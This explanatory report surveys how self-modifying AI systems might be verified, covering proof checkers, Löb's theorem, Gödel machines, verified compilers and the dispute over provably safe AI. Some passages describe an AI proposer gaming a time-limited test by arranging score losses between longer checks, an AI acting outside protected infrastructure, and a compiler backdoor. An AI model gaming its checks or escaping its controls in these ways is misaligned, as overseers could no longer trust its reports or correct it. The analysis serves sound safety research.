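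Philipp had a similar experience with his description of what programs mean in logic. It failed four of six independent reviews, although it had passed all of the agents' own tests every time. In the fourth review, a reviewer found that two trusted programs could read the same text differently, which made it possible to certify a false claim. Philipp now compares how these programs read millions of randomly altered files. He also keeps every false claim that a reviewer got past the system as a permanent test.

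### Who checks the checker

Every remedy so far relies on something else that could be wrong. A proof of the checker's correctness needs another checker, and auditors make mistakes. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that every verifier needs a further verifier, so nobody ever reaches complete certainty, and the chain typically stops at a person whose reasoning nobody can verify. He adds that letting a verifier check itself doesn't help, because the error in a faulty verifier might make it report that it is correct.

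In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a hidden back door whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. The compiler also recognises its own source code, and when it compiles that code, it builds both behaviours into the new compiler. The programmer can then delete the code for these behaviours from the compiler's source. Readers will find nothing wrong in the source of either program, but every new compiler built with the old one will still behave the same way. A compiler of this kind could make a proof checker with correct source code approve certain false proofs.

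A person who reads the checker in machine language, as Appel and colleagues intended, doesn't have to trust a compiler. This is possible only if the checker is very small. Philipp builds two checkers with unrelated compilers, so an attacker would have to tamper with both compilers. People who worry about faulty hardware can repeat the check on a different kind of processor. Checking a proof is often so quick that repeating it adds almost no time.

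Yampolskiy is right that none of this leads to certainty. But his argument applies equally to a verifier with 200,000 trusted lines of code and one with 2,700, and the smaller one deserves more confidence. In practice, the regress ends with a part that is small enough for several people to read in full, agrees with separately written programs, and has withstood determined attacks. Its users accept that it may still contain an error.

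That chance is the probability q in the earlier formula for a shared flaw. If users later discover a flaw, they can repair some of the damage as long as they kept the certificate for every change. They can run the old certificates through the corrected checker to find which approvals no longer stand. They should do this on a separate machine, since a wrongly approved change may have tampered with the records or the checker itself.

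## What a proof leaves out: the policy and the model of the world

Even if every part of the trusted computing base is correct, the verifier can approve a harmful change, because it checks changes against the policy and the policy may not forbid that harm. For example, the scheduler described earlier passes the eBPF verifier but starves some tasks.

Approving such a change is not a false approval, because the change satisfies the policy. The fault is in the policy, and improving the verifier can't fix it. A verifier with fewer false rejections may even approve more harmful changes. In the earlier example, the sound verifier approved 500 of 900 safe changes. Suppose that 10 of the 900 do some harm that the policy doesn't mention. If they are as easy to prove safe as the others, the verifier will approve five or six of them, and a verifier with no false rejections would approve all ten.

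### Freedom that the policy leaves

Policies often leave details open on purpose. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Chlipala (2026) describes a company e-mail server whose policy states which messages a user should receive but lets the server list them in any order. The server can then list messages in the order they are stored on disk, which is fast, but it can also choose an order based on somebody else's mail. Suppose an employee's inbox is the same in two situations, and only his boss's inbox differs. If the server orders the employee's messages differently in each, he can learn something about his boss's mail, even though both orders satisfy the policy.

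The leak can be large. Ten messages can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, so the order of one list can encode any four letters of a password.

A proof that the server satisfies this policy covers every order, including the one a spy would pick. A policy that prevents the leak has to compare different runs, as the earlier rule against revealing a password does. It must require that the employee see the same list whatever his boss's inbox contains. This requirement is called noninterference.

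Requiring one fixed order, such as newest first, would stop this leak. A compiler is harder to restrict in this way, because every program has many correct translations into machine code and the compiler needs the freedom to choose among them to find faster ones. Chlipala points out that a compiler serving many customers who keep their source code secret could reveal one customer's code to another through its choice of translations, even if every translation were correct.

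### Quantities that the policy omits

Suppose the policy now requires the server to list messages newest first. The employee gets the same list whatever his boss's inbox contains, but the server may take longer to produce it when that inbox is full, and he can time it. The designers can add a rule that the total time must not depend on other people's mail. In Chlipala's next version of the example, the server obeys that rule but writes to memory at different moments depending on whether the boss's inbox is full. A spy who rents space on the same cloud computer and keeps checking the shared memory for changes could tell whether it is.

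Cryptographic software has a similar problem. Programmers try to make its running time independent of secret keys, partly by avoiding branches that depend on them. *cryptoint 20250424* (2025), the release page of a cryptographic library, describes compilers adding branches where earlier versions had produced constant-time code. The new compilers still translate the programs correctly by the usual standard, which covers a program's results but not its timing. A verifier that used this standard as its policy would approve the compiler upgrade. One of the library's defences is a variable that is always zero but that the compiler must treat as unpredictable, which stops it from simplifying the surrounding code.

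### Scores with a time limit

A time limit makes a score possible to check, but the system can get steadily worse even when the gate makes no mistakes. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this happens. Their impossibility theorems don't apply to this construction, because the gate only has to run each program for a fixed number of steps.

Suppose a program is given six tasks. Its true score is the number it eventually gets right, and its tested score is the number it gets right within T steps. On some tasks the program waits T + 1 steps before giving the right answer, so those tasks count toward its true score but not its tested score.

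| Version | Right in time | Right but too late | Wrong | Tested score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 1–6 | none | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 2–5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 1, 2, 3 | none | 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one slow task and breaks another. The policy requires a higher tested score, so the gate correctly approves all three updates. The tested score rises from 0 to 3 while the true score falls from 6 to 3. With 2k tasks, k updates can halve the true score in the same way.

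This decline can happen without an adversary. None of the programs predicts the gate's verdict, and the proposer might sincerely be trying to make the system faster. The construction shows only that such a decline is possible, not how common it is. But any team that tests each version under a strict time limit, and never checks the slower answers, could miss one.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a proxy for harm may match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once a system optimises for the proxy. A policy may therefore need to be more accurate for a capable proposer than for a weak one.

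### The gap between the model and the world

A proof about a program also depends on a model of the machine that runs it. Modern processors predict which way a branch will go and start on the instructions there before the outcome is certain. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can leave traces that reveal secrets. Arranz Olmos and colleagues found programs that protect their secrets even with this prediction, but lose the protection when compiled with GCC, a widely used compiler, or with the compiler for Jasmin, a language for cryptographic code. A gap of this kind can be closed once somebody has noticed it. They included the prediction in their model and proved that a small compiler of their own preserves the protection.

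Proofs about software usually assume that the hardware works as described. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the physical properties of the hardware.

The surroundings are harder to model than the processor. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that certain kinds of internal flaw would not make the onboard software fail. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, removing every software failure would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to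 40%.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to make such assumptions part of the proof. Their designs have a world model, which describes what would happen as a result of each thing the AI does, and a verifier that checks the AI against a policy stated in terms of that model. They also calculate what a proof is worth if the model may be wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, a system with a valid proof stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least:

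(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is the same formula as for repeated approvals, so the guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows. The actual chance of safety may be much higher, since an error in the model won't necessarily cause harm, but the proof doesn't establish that.

When we don't know what a person will do, the model can include everything they might do. The proof must then hold in every case, which makes the guarantee more reliable but causes more false rejections. If the model of a road includes drivers who might swerve at any moment, the verifier may be unable to approve any useful way of driving.

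It may be impossible to state the policy for a system that learns and talks to people. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Designers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes.

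Another option is to learn the policy from human judgements. However much data there is, many different policies fit most sources of it equally well, and the learned policy is usually a neural network that nobody can read. A proof that a system satisfies such a policy would be valid even where the policy is mistaken, so the verifier could make the same errors as a learned classifier.

### The dispute over provably safe AI

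Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In their plan, AI systems discover useful algorithms and turn them into proof-carrying code, and powerful hardware runs only such code. The AI may write the code and the proofs but not the proof checker, and people decide, with AI assistance, what requirements the code must satisfy. Proof is attractive because no adversary, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

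They also argue that a computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. For a property of the computer alone, this is right in principle, since someone could examine every state. But even a small computer has far too many states to examine, and the shortest proof may be too long to write down. Failing to find a proof is therefore weak evidence of a flaw. The argument also doesn't apply to harm that the property doesn't cover.

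Dickson accepts that AI will probably make proofs easier to find, but he expects it to help much less with policies and models, which he considers harder. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a DNA synthesis machine that will not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson argues that to predict how a new virus would affect people, researchers would have to simulate it inside a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need a detailed description of a body to start from. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the same subject, likens such proposals to asking for a thousand years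 of progress in microbiology.

Dickson also argues that, even with a perfect simulation, the owner of a synthesis machine would still have to know that it is the machine the proof describes, with no manufacturing defects or hidden back doors. That would require repeated physical inspection. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect anything, so that person can't rely on a proof about the chatbot's software to know which software is answering.

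One reader objected that Dickson had attacked a much broader claim than the one in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which mentions synthesizers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Checking an order against a list of known pathogens doesn't require a simulated body. The objection is fair for that example, but Dickson also quotes a more ambitious example, in which the proof would limit the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence. Checking against a list would also miss new pathogens. Dickson also writes that advocates expect failure rates of 0%, but Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a proven upper limit on the probability of failure.

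In the discussion under the essay, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not with his conclusion. He replied that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems so that proofs are possible. He also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have reliable models based on it. Another participant answered that engineers rely on separate approximations for each kind of problem, usually guided by measurements, and that nobody could predict in detail how water freezes from fundamental physics alone. A verifier can make only limited use of a complete theory if nobody can calculate what follows from it.

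The discussion also clarified which policies people can write. A programmer can prove that a program never overruns its memory, or never runs two motors in opposite directions. One participant asked how anyone would state that a program never triggers an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. Each message the program sends might be normal. The policy would have to cover every way normal messages could harm any other system, and the verifier doesn't have those systems' code. A policy that forbids the program to affect anything outside itself would be exact, but it would make the program useless.

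Omohundro said he aimed to protect infrastructure so that a specified class of attackers cannot break specified rules, such as a rule against leaking cryptographic keys. Such a policy is much easier to state than one covering everything an AI might do. But as another participant replied, an AI could build what it needed outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge" and said his long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure.

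In reply to doubts about world models, Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate enough models of the world must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a plan needs only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover every route. They also point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a system can check explicit assumptions while it runs and switch to a backup when one fails. For example, a self-driving car might slow down and stop in weather that its model doesn't cover.

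Events since 2024 fit the part of the argument on which the two sides agree. In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. The AI agents in Philipp's 2026 project wrote machine-checked proofs on a large scale, but his description in logic of what programs mean repeatedly failed independent review. Stating the problem correctly was difficult even though he only had to describe software.

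Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a case where the policy is easy to state. An automated method extracted the algorithm that a neural network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it as ordinary code. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Unlike addition, a chatbot's behavior has no agreed standard of correctness.

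### Narrow policies, menus and longer tests

Designers can choose policies they know how to state exactly. Besides the DNA synthesizers, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in a certain place or for a limited time. They add that a whole system can be easier to describe than its parts. For example, engineers can specify that a car must not hit anything, even though nobody can say exactly what it means for the car's software to recognise every object correctly.

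A narrow policy leaves out most kinds of harm, so it matters which ones it covers. For a self-modifying system, one good rule would forbid every version from altering the backups or the record of changes. The rule is exact, and it protects what operators need to recover from harm that the policy doesn't cover.

Chlipala suggests limiting the freedom that a policy leaves by having the designers give the system a menu of permitted behaviours. Each behaviour fixes every detail and is safe on its own, and the system must choose one and keep to it. For the e-mail server, the menu might be newest first, oldest first or alphabetical by sender. The proposer can still pick the fastest, but the server can no longer choose a new order for each request. If the server could put ten messages in any order, each list could carry almost 22 bits of secret information, whereas a single choice among three orders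 can carry less than two bits in total, and none if the server makes it without access to anyone's mail.

Chlipala has already applied the idea to compilers. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) starts from the problem that a specification has to leave some details open for future changes, but people still expect limits on how those details are settled. In the paper's method, each run of the compiler fixes one behaviour, and only non-secret information may influence which one. Conoly and colleagues checked the resulting theorem in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq.

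Chlipala writes that with a well-designed menu the system "gets to surprise us exactly once". A system that modifies itself might choose again with each new version, and could surprise its designers each time. They would have to make the choice permanent or ensure that secrets never influence it. They would also have to write the menu. Chlipala imagines one on which every item respects human rights, but writing it would require an exact definition of respecting human rights, and nobody has that kind of definition for harmful advice from a chatbot.

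For scores with a time limit, Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the limit short for routine updates and occasionally retesting with a longer one. In the six-task example, a limit long enough to include the delayed answers would give the four versions scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3. If the operators ran this test after the second update, they would see that the score had fallen from 6 to 4 and could restore the original if they had kept it.

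The longer test finds the loss only after the system has been running the worse version. It also has a time limit, so answers that take even longer don't count. A proposer that knows the schedule could arrange for losses to occur between the longer tests, or only in tasks that take longer than those tests allow. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score could fall under such a proposer.

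## When the change is to the verifier itself

So far in this report, the verifier has mostly stayed the same while it judged changes to other code. But a system that can rewrite itself may also propose a new verifier, such as one that is faster or accepts more safe programs. The current verifier then has to judge its own replacement, and a theorem of logic makes this harder than judging other programs.

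### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a system that can rewrite any of its software. Its starting code runs a problem solver, which interacts with the outside world and earns rewards, alongside a proof searcher, which looks for rewrites worth making. Its axioms describe the hardware, the starting code, the rewards, the resources that computation uses, and whatever the designers know about the environment. The searcher can therefore prove theorems about any part of the machine, including itself. This isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text, as program q did earlier.

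The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule to earlier lines, or recording part of the machine's current memory as an observed fact. No false step can get in, so checking a proof is trivial. The machine rewrites itself when the last line of a proof has this form:

u(switch at time t) > u(don't switch at time t)

Here u is usually the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life. The time t is set slightly in the future because checking takes time. If t hasn't passed yet, the machine waits until t and then runs the rewrite, which may replace all of its software.

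The right-hand side covers everything that would happen if the machine kept its current code, including any better rewrite the searcher would find later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 105 but delete the searcher, which would otherwise soon find a rewrite worth 120. Keeping the current code is then worth about 120, so the inequality is false. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it now is better than waiting for another. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also need to be true. If they were consistent but misdescribed the environment, the searcher could prove from them that a harmful rewrite is useful.

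Schmidhuber let the machine rewrite its searcher because the initial one would be too slow to be useful in practice. The initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives shorter ones a larger share. If the programs use 10 kinds of instruction, one that is 20 instructions long gets about 1/10²⁰ of the time, so finding its proof takes about 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. The search still counts as optimal in theory because this factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. A fixed searcher would stay that slow, but a Gödel machine can replace its searcher once it proves that a replacement is better.

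Schmidhuber expects most such rewrites to speed up parts of the searcher. But if the best policy were to press a lever forever, the machine might delete the searcher. It could even change its utility function, but only if the change is better according to the current one.

The machine misses improvements that have no proof and those it can't prove within its time and memory. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. But engineers often adopt improvements based on good test results, and the Statistical Gödel Machine does the same.

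Later rewrites raise a more serious difficulty. Schmidhuber argues that they will not be destructive, because the machine makes its first rewrite only if that rewrite is provably useful for all the later ones it affects. The old machine therefore has to prove something about rewrites that the new machine will choose using its own proofs. The natural argument is that these rewrites will be useful because the new machine will make only rewrites that it has proved useful.

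Schmidhuber thinks it may be easy to justify a rewrite that makes part of the searcher twice as fast. If the machine gives the saved time to its problem solver, it may be able to prove the benefit directly. But if the benefit comes from finding further rewrites sooner, the machine has to prove that the rewrites its searcher approves are good. Löb's theorem (1955) severely limits when a system can prove this.

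### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". T can express □φ as a statement about numbers, so it can prove things about its own proofs. Löb's theorem is:

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can already prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this as a proof system being unable to trust itself except when it already knows the answer.

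The proof uses three facts about T:

- If T proves A, then T also proves □A.
- T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- T proves that if □A, then □□A.

It also uses a sentence L that refers to itself, built with the same kind of construction as program q. L says "if T proves L, then φ", so T proves that L is equivalent to □L → φ. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. The argument then goes as follows, with every step inside T:

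1. By the definition of L, L → (□L → φ).
2. Step 1 has a proof, so by the first two facts, □L → □(□L → φ).
3. By the third fact, □L → □□L. Combining this with step 2 gives □L → □φ.
4. By the supposition, □φ → φ, so □L → φ.
5. Step 4 is exactly what L says, so L is true.
6. T has now proved L, so □L. By step 4, φ.

The argument holds for any sentence φ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the same three facts, together with self-referential sentences, make many standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on one of these logics. The paper presents two alternatives that avoid the problem. Any such alternative must give up at least one of the proof's assumptions.

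### Why a system can't approve its own copy

In their 2013 draft on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to systems that build their own successors. Suppose a system takes an action a only after finding a proof in T that a is safe, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it has to prove in T that whatever the successor does will be safe. From the successor's code, it can prove:

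if the successor does a, then □(a is safe)

But it needs to prove:

if the successor does a, then a is safe

The missing step is □(a is safe) → (a is safe), for every action a. If T proved every instance of this, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every action is safe, including the unsafe ones. A theory that never proves an unsafe action safe therefore can't prove the missing step for every action, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle.

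The system wouldn't need the missing step if it could predict exactly what the successor will do, or if it could prove in advance that each available action is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want a solution that doesn't depend on either ability. Under what they call the Vingean principle, a system should be able to approve a successor without knowing its particular actions, because a successor whose every action the system can predict is hardly more capable than the system itself.

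The system can approve successors that use a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T with added axioms stating that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ have the same relation to T₁, and so on. A system that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten replacements, the current version uses T and can't approve another successor of this kind. Mathematicians can extend the series beyond all the finite numbers, but a system that starts there still runs out of weaker theories in the series after finitely many replacements, because every descending path through it is finite.

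Each replacement also loses some mathematical strength. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that keeps growing new ones, and the player eventually wins whichever heads they cut. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. Adding the axioms that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true makes the general proof possible. A successor that uses plain Peano arithmetic therefore can't prove a general fact that its predecessor, which had those axioms, could.

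A proposer can often get around an ordinary false rejection by reworking the change, but the obstacle blocks a whole class of successors, however they are written. For example, a successor might differ from the current version only in having a faster sorting routine. The system may be able to prove that the two routines always give the same results, and even that the successor will act exactly as it would. But it has no general proof that its own future actions will be safe, so it has none for the successor's either. For the same reason, it can't approve an exact copy of itself.

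A more lenient policy would accept any successor that is no worse than the current version. Schmidhuber describes a relaxed form of his inequality that does this by replacing > with ≥. If switching itself has no downside, an exact copy passes. But a successor with a better proof searcher will find proofs that the current version would have missed, and will act differently as a result. To show that those actions are no worse, the system again needs the missing step.

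Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two constructions in which the theories never run out. One is an endless series of theories, each of which trusts the next only if a particular number does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. A theory can check this for any one number but not for all of them at once, which keeps the series consistent. But the theories also prove that set theory is inconsistent, which few mathematicians believe.

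The other construction uses an unspecified number k. If a successor proves an action safe for k steps, its predecessor can conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps, as long as k is greater than zero. The designers know that k can be as large as they like, but the system can't prove that k is greater than zero. It is also unclear what k would mean in a real system. These constructions show that a system can approve successors without endlessly losing strength, but neither gives a sensible set of beliefs for a system to act on.

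### The 2013 dispute over requiring proofs

The obstacle is easy to mistake for undecidability, as a critic of this research did in an online exchange in 2013. The critic, who had worked on program verification, pointed out that programmers regularly prove facts about programs even though the general problem is undecidable. A self-modifying system can also choose changes that are easy to analyse. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and record every transition that might occur between them. An algorithm can then answer questions about the resulting model. More generally, the critic suggested that the system could require a proof of safety with every change. This would rule out safe changes that have no proof, but that didn't seem very restrictive to the critic.

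A defender of the research replied that the work had started with requiring a proof for every change, and that safe changes that can't be proved safe had never been the difficulty. The critic's proposal relied on the inference that a system that demands proofs of safety will have safe successors, because any change with such a proof is safe. People can reason this way about the system, but Löb's theorem prevents the system from reasoning this way about a successor that uses the same theory.

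The defender also explained why the system would need to. The people who build the first version can't analyse the millionth, which a far more capable predecessor will have designed, so they have to argue in general terms that each version installs only safe successors. The first version needs the same general argument because it can't analyse the millionth either.

The critic still found the argument too abstract and asked for a concrete system that the obstacle would stop. Experience with verification tools suggested to him that it would not stop real systems. The defender could offer only toy models and admitted being unable to write down a self-rewriting general AI that ran into the obstacle, because nobody could write down any general AI.

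The critic and the defender disagreed largely because they had different kinds of change in mind. Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle when the existing verifier can analyse what the new code does, as it can with a new scheduler. It becomes one when the only reason to expect the new version to act safely is that its own verifier will check its actions. The critic was therefore right about most changes that engineers verify today, and the defender was right that requiring a proof doesn't solve the problem for successors with their own verifier.

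### Keeping the checker fixed

Designers can avoid the obstacle by not letting the system change its proof checker. Every version then has to send its proposals to the same checker. The system never has to prove that the checker is trustworthy, but its designers have to believe that it is.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reaches a similar idea from theory. An agent can't even affirm that the reasoning it uses before a modification is sound. The problem becomes manageable if the successor may think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its own code it may rewrite.

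Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind, described in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*. Its agents use a language model to write mathematical proofs for the proof assistant Lean. An agent may change its instructions, tools, way of working and the procedure it uses to rewrite itself, but not Lean, the scoring program or the code that manages the test problems.

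The fixed part rechecks each proof instead of relying on an agent's report of success. It rejects proofs that use Lean's placeholders for missing steps, and it doesn't let an agent replace the theorem with an easier one. The agents' code runs in separate processes on a copy of their files. If the system detects a change to a protected file, it reverses or rejects the change and records it.

The starting agent made one attempt at each proof, with no way to repair it, and solved 12.7% of 244 test problems. After 15 generations of rewriting, with practice problems that became harder as the agents improved, the best agent solved 45.1%. In a comparison run with the same practice problems throughout, the best agent solved 32.0%. This is weak evidence that the harder problems helped, because Li and colleagues tested only two agents from the comparison run and more from the first, and the best of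 a larger group tends to score higher. But the results show that a system can get much better at finding proofs while its checker stays the same.

However, Lean checks only the proofs that agents produce, not whether their changes to themselves are safe. A rewritten agent only has to run and return its results in the right form before the system tests it. A bad rewrite can waste time and solve fewer problems, but it can't get a false theorem accepted unless the fixed part has a flaw. This protection is enough because the agents' only important output is proofs. A system that also sends messages or controls machines would need a check on those actions too.

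With a fixed checker, the system can never adopt a stronger logic. A proposer can still introduce new proof methods by proving them correct in the existing logic, as in Appel's version of proof-carrying code, so this limit matters less than it may seem. But the checker will still reject some safe programs, such as the earlier program r, which can be certified only with stronger axioms. A fixed checker also keeps its bugs. After the flaws that people found in Lean in 2026, the system's operators would want to replace the checker themselves, through a route the system can't access.

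### A new checker that accepts nothing new

A system can also replace its checker safely if it proves only that the new one accepts no statement that the old logic couldn't already prove. The theorem prover Milawa, which Jared Davis presented in his 2009 dissertation, works this way. It starts with a small checker that accepts only very basic steps, so proofs of realistic size can become enormous. A more powerful checker might accept a whole algebraic simplification as a single step. Before Milawa switches to the new checker, the current one has to accept a proof of this statement:

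for every formula φ, if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then φ has a proof in the original logic

The statement is only about what the two programs accept, not whether φ is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the old checker from accepting a proof of the statement. Davis used this method to take Milawa through a series of increasingly powerful checkers. If the original logic proves nothing false, none of the later checkers can accept a false theorem.

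A gate for self-modifications could have the same rule. Its new verifier would approve a change only if the old logic could prove that change safe. In the sorting example, the old verifier can't prove that its faster copy will approve only safe changes, but it may well be able to prove that the copy approves only what the original would. The designers then supply the missing step by deciding that this proof is enough to justify a switch.

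The guarantee depends on the original logic and checker being sound, which Milawa can't establish for itself. Magnus Myreen and Davis later proved their soundness in HOL4, a separate proof assistant, and extended the proof down to the machine code. People who rely on that result have to trust HOL4 instead.

No later checker can prove anything that was unprovable at the start. Later checkers can only be faster and work with shorter proofs, but this can still reduce false rejections. If a proof takes a billion basic steps but only a thousand large ones, the new checker may approve in seconds a change that the old one would have rejected because it ran out of time.

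### Compilers that compile themselves

Programmers often use a compiler to compile its own source code, which is a simple form of self-modification. For a verified compiler, they have proved a theorem like this:

for every source program P, the machine code that the compiler produces for P behaves as P does

The compiler's own source code is one such P, so the theorem covers it too. Suppose the installed compiler behaves as its source code says. When it compiles that source, the result also behaves as the source says, so it is another correct compiler. The same argument applies each time a new compiler compiles the source, so by induction every compiler in the series is correct.

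CakeML is a verified compiler that can compile itself. CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, can't, because it compiles C but is written in the language of the proof assistant Rocq. Chlipala, whose e-mail server appeared earlier, proposes using self-compiling verified compilers to study how systems can improve themselves safely.

Löb's theorem doesn't interfere here, because the compiler doesn't rely on future proofs to decide what is safe. One theorem about its behaviour covers every program it will translate. But the induction needs a correct starting point. If the first installed compiler contains a back door like Thompson's, it doesn't behave as its source code specifies, so the induction has no valid base case.

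The theorem also limits how much the compiler can improve. Suppose a compiler always gives the same output for the same source. Compiling itself may make it faster, but the new version translates every program exactly as the old one did. If it compiles the same source again, it produces an identical copy of itself, so the improvement ends after one round.

Chlipala wants a compiler that searches many possible translations in parallel. A faster version could examine more of them in the same time and find better ones, so the compiler could keep improving. But the theorem must then allow the compiler to choose among translations. As in the e-mail example, that choice could leak secrets unless the policy restricts it.

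If someone adds a new optimisation to the compiler's source code, the old theorem doesn't show that the optimisation is correct. Someone has to prove the theorem again for the new source, and a proof assistant outside the loop has to check the proof. Self-compilation therefore lets a system replace its compiler many times using one proof, but the system still relies on a fixed checker for changes in what the compiler does.

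### Replacing proof with probability

Löb's theorem is about proofs, but a system might instead rely on its successor's judgement because that judgement is probably right. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a procedure that estimates a quantity from the arguments it has seen and can revise the estimate later. If the procedure sees a convincing argument that there is an unseen argument that the quantity is large, it could raise its estimate straight away. This would be a form of trust in its own reasoning. The paper calls it plausible that such a procedure could have this trust, but doesn't prove it.

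*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives some first theorems about agents that maximise expected utility. In the paper, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. An agent that trusts its own later decisions in this sense has no reason to rewrite itself. The agents in the theorems follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation.

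In the simplest theorem, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once, and only its outward behaviour affects its utility. For any plan that includes a self-modification, an equally good plan produces the same behaviour without one, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already planned everything doesn't have to trust any later decision.

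Their main theorem is about an agent that chooses one response at a time. Suppose it could modify itself now in a way that forces a particular response in some later situation. The proof compares four options, and by the agent's own estimate, each is at least as good as the one before:

1. Make the modification.
2. Do something that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, and later give the same response anyway.
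3. Choose the best combination of an action now that modifies nothing and a later response.
4. Choose the best action now that modifies nothing, and leave the later response to the usual decision procedure.

The agent therefore has no reason to prefer the modification. It only needs to know that it will use its usual procedure later, not what it will do.

The step from option 3 to option 4 needs strong assumptions. Before the agent knows which available response is best, it must expect its later choice to be worth at least as much as that response. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

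The theorem also assumes that the agent's separate choices don't work against each other. In one example, an agent presses a red or green button twice and forgets the first press before making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% sure that its other choice will be red, then red has an expected value of $4 and green only $2. It may therefore press red both times and get $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would have a good reason to change how it makes decisions, so the theorem has to exclude cases like this.

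Each modification may also change only one later response and may not force further modifications. This restriction excludes the long chains of successors that made the Löbian obstacle seem important. Demski and colleagues expect to relax it but think some limits will remain, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself. They present their results as mathematical sketches.

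Even with weaker assumptions, a theorem of this kind wouldn't replace a sound verifier. It shows that an agent has no reason to change itself, not that its actions are safe, and it could also hold for an agent with harmful goals. It also rules out only a strict preference for self-modification, so the agent may still modify itself when doing so looks as good as the alternative.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption that the agent knows the value of its later choices. If the agent underestimates that value by at most ε, a self-modification can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. An agent that undervalues its later choice by 0.1 might therefore make a modification that lowers its expected utility by up to 0.1. To rule this out in the long run, ε has to shrink towards zero for every available modification at once as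 the agent learns. The theorem doesn't show that any agent will learn this well.
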